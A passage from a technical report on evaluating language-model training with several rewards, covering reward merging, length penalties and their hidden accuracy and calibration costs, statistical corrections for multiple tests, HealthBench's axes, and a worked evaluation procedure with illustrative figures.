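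The best models for the separate rewards are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and merging them by averaging gives (2, 0). But the best model for equally weighted rewards is (2, −0.6), because $r_2$ is much more sensitive to $y$ than $r_1$ is. The merged model gets an average reward of −3.5, while the best possible is −2.6.

Xie and colleagues instead train each model on a mixture of the rewards. If one model is trained with 60 percent of the weight on $r_1$ and the other with 60 percent on $r_2$, the merged model comes within 0.001 of the best average reward. In the paper's experiments with language models, merging models trained on mixtures also gave better combinations than merging models trained on single rewards.

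### Missing scores and disputed weights

None of these methods protects a quality that nobody scores. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, had language models grade answers for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. An answer counted as a good example only if it scored at least about 7 out of 10 on all three, so a high score on one couldn't make up for a low score on another. After training on the good examples and on answers that had failed on all three, Mistral-7B's average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 7.41 to 7.50, but its mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suspect that the conciseness grader penalized long derivations and that the data contained few mathematical prompts. MT-Bench has only 80 questions across eight categories, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

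An overall preference score may reflect qualities that a rubric omits. Xia and colleagues found that a single preference reward model, with no rubric, gave a late Arena-Hard score of 77.08, higher than any of their rubric-only rewards. They then subtracted whatever the rubric's dimensions could predict from the preference score and used the remainder as an extra dimension. This raised the late score to 79.58, compared with 78.13 without the subtraction. But the remainder also includes anything else that raises the preference score, which may be length or a confident tone. Arena-Hard also measures overall preference, so it wouldn't necessarily reveal the harm from rewarding such traits.

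People also have to choose the weights and minimums. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), the policy had to achieve 70 percent of the available gain in estimated helpfulness, a figure that, according to the paper, doesn't come from any outside standard of welfare. A Pareto front shows how much of one quality each choice gives up for another, but people can reasonably choose different points on it. People with impaired vision, for example, disagreed about whether correct or complete captions mattered more. A model that takes the weights as an input, like the one in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, could serve both groups if users know which weights they want.

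## How should an evaluation be broken down to be trusted?

A trustworthy evaluation measures several qualities separately in the trained model's own answers and compares the results with those for a suitable baseline. Scores on a fixed set of answers can't replace this, because training changes which answers a model gives. Separate scores can still mislead, because with enough of them at least one is likely to fall by chance, and two that fall together may reflect the same loss.

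### A length penalty with a hidden cost

Lamparth and colleagues tested what can happen when researchers correct a known fault in a reward. Reward models often favor long answers, and a common correction is to subtract a penalty for length:

$$r=r_{\text{RM}}-\lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and λ is the strength of the penalty. At λ = 8, an answer that is 50 tokens shorter gains 4 points.

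The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with GRPO on ordinary chat requests for 600 steps. They used three penalty strengths (0, 4 and 8) and trained four models at each strength, changing only the random seed. They asked every model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which it had to answer in its own words while stating its confidence. They also measured sycophancy by challenging each model's answers and counting how often it abandoned a correct one.

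| Measure | Original model | Trained, no penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

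The stronger penalty shortened answers by 17 percent, as intended, but the model also became more confident and got far more trivia questions wrong. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at about their original levels, so the penalty, rather than RLHF alone, caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. The changes at λ = 4 were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

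Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removes expressions of doubt, which take up words and tend to get low scores from reward models. They didn't test this directly, and it explains the higher confidence better than it explains the wrong answers, since deleting "I'm not sure" doesn't make an answer false. The experiment covers only one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

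Other ways of rewarding brevity may do less harm. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that subtracting a length penalty from the reward severely damaged performance at every penalty strength, because a model can earn reward just by writing less. Multiplying the reward by a length factor avoided this damage.

Giving a bonus for brevity only to correct answers can still discourage correct answers. In *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 model, a correct answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 if it was longer, while a wrong answer earned nothing. The average reward is then about 0.75 times the share of correct answers. Once more than two thirds of answers are correct, the average exceeds 0.5, so every longer correct answer earns less than average and training makes it less likely. In one run, scores fell on both a science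 test and a mathematics competition.

### Why a fixed set of answers isn't enough

Researchers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by counting how often it prefers the better of two. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can always distinguish a real correction from a change that just moves the fault elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

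It uses normally distributed qualities, as in the worked example on accuracy and completeness. Suppose the reward adds up length, confidence and accuracy with equal weights, but only accuracy matters to users. The correction removes the weight on length. Each quality then changes by minus its covariance with length, divided by β. This covariance depends on the model in training, so the same correction can have four different results (with β and all variances equal to 1):

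| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Real correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Fault moved to confidence |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward, the correction and the fixed answers are the same in every row, so any test on those answers gives the same score. (The paper's own example uses a positive correlation between the two unwanted features, so the second one falls. Its definition counts any change in an unwanted feature, even a decline, as a moved fault.)

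The proof shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-*n* sampling and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. Fixed tests are therefore informative but can't replace a test of the trained model. However, if the fixed answers come from the starting model itself and β is known, researchers can reweight them by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained model favors answers that the starting model rarely writes.

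A second theorem shows that it would be enough to train one policy with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, then compare their average true quality and their average level of each unwanted feature. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because these averages define the four results. The theorem assumes that the rewards and features are bounded, that no two features duplicate each other, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. The last condition can fail in practice. For example, a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks.

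The hardest requirement is knowing the true quality and listing the unwanted features. The length experiment used TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true quality. With MMLU accuracy instead, the same runs would have shown confidence rising with no measured loss of quality. The method also can't detect a fault that moves to an unlisted feature, or changes that cancel out in the average.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the result. They applied it to five reward models, each picking the best of 64 answers per prompt. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, which compete for selection, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The chosen answers got worse with two reward models and better with two, though all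 the differences were small. Another correction, from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, improved the chosen answers with four of the five reward models and made them worse with the fifth.

They then surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases. Five showed a loss of true quality in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the retests just described. Twelve others reported better outputs but didn't track enough other features to rule out that the fault had moved to one of them. The remaining 13 didn't isolate or measure the correction's effect on output quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained model's answers were. The standard is strict, requiring evidence that no listed unwanted feature changed except the one the researchers meant to correct, so these results don't mean that the corrections failed.

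### How a breakdown can mislead

Suppose training changed nothing, and a developer tests $k$ independent measures at the usual 5 percent significance level. The chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{k}$$

If an evaluation tests ten independent measures at the 5 percent significance level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent. The chance is usually lower when the measures overlap. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) considers the six possible comparisons among four models. The chance of a false alarm would be 26 percent if the comparisons were independent, but was about 19 percent in a simulation.

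The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten measures, a 5 percent level becomes 0.5 percent for each. This makes real effects easier to miss, as *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (2023) notes. A test that would detect a decline 80 percent of the time at the 5 percent level detects it only about half the time at 0.5 percent.

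Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5 percent divided by ten, the next with 5 percent divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs among nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking weren't significant. For long lists of measures, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions* (2024) describes, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results.

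Lamparth and colleagues deliberately make no correction for testing many measures, because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a fault that has moved. A developer with enough data can reduce both risks by flagging declines at the 5 percent level and then retesting the flagged measures on fresh answers. With ten unchanged measures, the chance that any is falsely flagged in both tests is 2.5 percent. If each test detects a real decline 80 percent of the time, both detect it 64 percent of the time, which is more often than with a Bonferroni correction.

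Two measures of the same quality can also disagree, as AlignScore and FactCC did for summaries. Under the stronger length penalty, accuracy rose by 1 point on MMLU and fell by 15 on TriviaQA. The average, a loss of 7 points, describes neither result. Reporting both results and describing the task in each test is more useful.

Other measures seem separate but partly count the same loss twice. In the length experiment, the gap between the model's average confidence and its accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those points and higher confidence for 4, so the rise in calibration error mostly reflects the fall in accuracy. The lower AUROC shows a separate loss, since the model's confidence became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

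Even the direction of a change can depend on the baseline. The original model abandoned 65 percent of its correct answers when challenged. Training without a penalty lowered this to 58 percent, and training with the weaker penalty left it at 65. The penalized model was therefore no worse than the original but worse than the unpenalized one, though the difference between the two trained models wasn't significant. The unpenalized model is the right baseline for judging the penalty, and the original model for judging the whole training process.

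Old scores can also be a poor baseline. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 system card that the comparison figures come from recent snapshots of earlier models and may differ slightly from those in previous cards. The card also shows results at several levels of reasoning effort, because a model's score depends on how much reasoning it does.

### HealthBench's five axes

HealthBench, discussed earlier mostly in terms of its single score, can also report qualities separately. OpenAI released it in 2025 with 5,000 health conversations and, according to *Medmarks* (2026), 48,562 different criteria. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. Context awareness means fitting the answer to the user's situation and asking for missing information. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the score is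 the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

In an example from *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a user reported that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis was getting worse and their oxygen was still dropping. The answer suggested a drug regimen but didn't make an early, clear emergency referral. It got 0 of 5 points for completeness and 5 of 5 for context awareness, for an overall score of 0.5. The axis scores show that something was missing, but the label "completeness" understates the failure to give the most urgent advice.

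HealthBench's axes also don't separately score some of the qualities in this report. Conciseness has no axis of its own, although it fell the most in the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. Expressing uncertainty counts toward accuracy, so a model could become less cautious and more factual without any change in its accuracy score. HealthBench does group conversations by theme, including uncertainty and the right amount of detail, but a theme score covers every aspect of the answers to those conversations.

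Published results by axis are patchy. On HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations, Ravichandran and colleagues report that their own company's assistant scored 0.75 for communication, 0.73 for accuracy, 0.71 for instruction following, 0.62 for context and 0.58 for completeness, and 0.68 overall. In *MedPsy* (2026), two small medical models did worst on context awareness and instruction following. The two projects would therefore need different improvements, which their overall scores don't show.

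OpenAI has also used HealthBench conversations to measure specific kinds of error. The last column below is a simple average of the other three.

| Model | Inaccuracies, hard conversations | Errors in urgent situations | Failures to adapt to global health context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 11.1% | 18.5% | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| o3 | 12.9% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

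From o1 to o3, the average error rate fell, but inaccuracies rose by 1.8 points. OpenAI's chart has no error bars, so the rise may be due to chance. GPT-5, released in 2025, did better on all three measures, so the earlier models' errors were not necessary for doing well elsewhere.

The original benchmark has become less useful for comparing newer models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical AI systems, dropped it because it barely distinguished the eight models in a trial. The project kept HealthBench Professional, which contains 525 conversations with clinicians and adjusts scores for answer length. LLM Reference, a site that collects published results, lists two models with raw scores of 58.7 and 55.4 and average answer lengths of 2,285 and 1,930 characters. After the adjustment, they score 57.0 and 55.8, which shrinks the gap between them by almost two thirds.

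### The case for a single number

A developer can release only one version as the default, and a hospital may be able to buy only one system. Five scores don't settle the choice until someone decides how much each matters. Combining the scores into a single number makes that decision explicit if the weights are public, and it requires only one significance test.

Rejecting every update that makes any quality worse would also block most improvements. If ten independent qualities were each equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would rise in only about one update in a thousand. A user may reasonably accept slightly longer answers in return for many fewer errors, and someone brainstorming story titles may not mind a small loss of accuracy.

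But an overall score is more useful to some users than to others. *InclusionMed* ranks 22 models by their average on five benchmarks. GPT-6 Luna came eighth on reasoning and twentieth on tasks where the model has to act. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), four leading models had nearly the same overall score, between 4.16 and 4.25, but their pass rates for triage (judging how urgently a patient needs care) ranged from 76 to 88 percent. A clinic that wants a model for triage should look at the triage pass rate first.

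How the score combines the qualities also matters. *KlinikeBench* (2026) counts a medical case as solved only if the model meets every criterion. Claude Opus 5 gave the right diagnosis in 90.7 percent of cases but solved only 29.4 percent. Under this rule, success on one criterion can't make up for failure on another, but the score doesn't show which criteria the model failed, and a case with one small omission counts the same as a complete failure.

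### A worked procedure

Suppose a developer trains a summarizer on people's overall preferences and wants to know what else changed. Before looking at any results, the developer chooses accuracy, completeness and conciseness as the main qualities and decides that a 2-point loss in accuracy would matter. The baseline is the supervised model that training starts from.

The developer saves the model after 200, 400 and 800 steps. Each version and the baseline summarize the same 1,000 new posts with the same decoding settings. To avoid a halo effect, separate groups of raters judge accuracy, completeness and overall preference, without knowing which model wrote each summary. The accuracy raters get the full post and enough time to check every claim. The developer also uses a second accuracy measure that was not used in training, in case the first has quirks.

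The developer also estimates accuracy at the baseline's length, for example with a regression. Both figures matter. The raw one describes what users will get, and the adjusted one helps show why it changed. The invented results might look like this:

| Training steps | Preferred to baseline | Accurate | Accurate at matched length | Complete | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | – | 84% | 84% | 60% | 30 |
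| 200 | 60% | 85% | 85% | 66% | 34 |
| 400 | 66% | 83% | 84% | 71% | 38 |
| 800 | 69% | 77% | 80% | 73% | 44 |

The last version scores highest on preference, but its accuracy is 7 points below the baseline's. Greater length explains only about 3 of those points.

The next step is to add error bars, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Because every version summarized the same posts, the developer can compare them post by post. If $b$ is the share of posts that only the baseline summarized accurately, $c$ is the share that only the new version did, and $n$ is the number of posts, the standard error of the difference is

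$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Three qualities at three checkpoints make nine tests, so with a Bonferroni correction the margin of error is 2.77 standard errors. At 800 steps, with $b$ = 11 percent and $c$ = 4 percent, the loss of accuracy is between 3.7 and 10.3 points. At 400 steps, with $b$ = 6 percent and $c$ = 5 percent, the change is between a loss of 3.9 points and a gain of 1.9. The fall at 400 steps isn't significant, but the interval doesn't rule out the 2-point loss the developer cares about. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 8,500 posts.

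These error bars account only for the choice of posts. Training again with a different seed might also change the result, and this can matter far more. In the length experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, accuracy under the stronger penalty was 41 percent. With 1,000 questions and a single model, the margin of error would be about 3 points, but across four training runs the interval ran from 29 to 52 percent. If the developer repeats the summarizer's training and three runs lose 5, 7 and 9 points at 800 steps, the 95 percent interval for the average loss is about 2 to 12 points.

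To choose a version, the developer still has to weigh the qualities against each other. If a point of accuracy is worth two points of completeness, the version at 400 steps has a net gain of 9 points over the baseline, and the version at 200 steps has a net gain of 8. If a point of accuracy is worth three points of completeness, the version at 200 steps is ahead. The version at 800 steps does worse than the baseline in both cases, even before counting its extra length.
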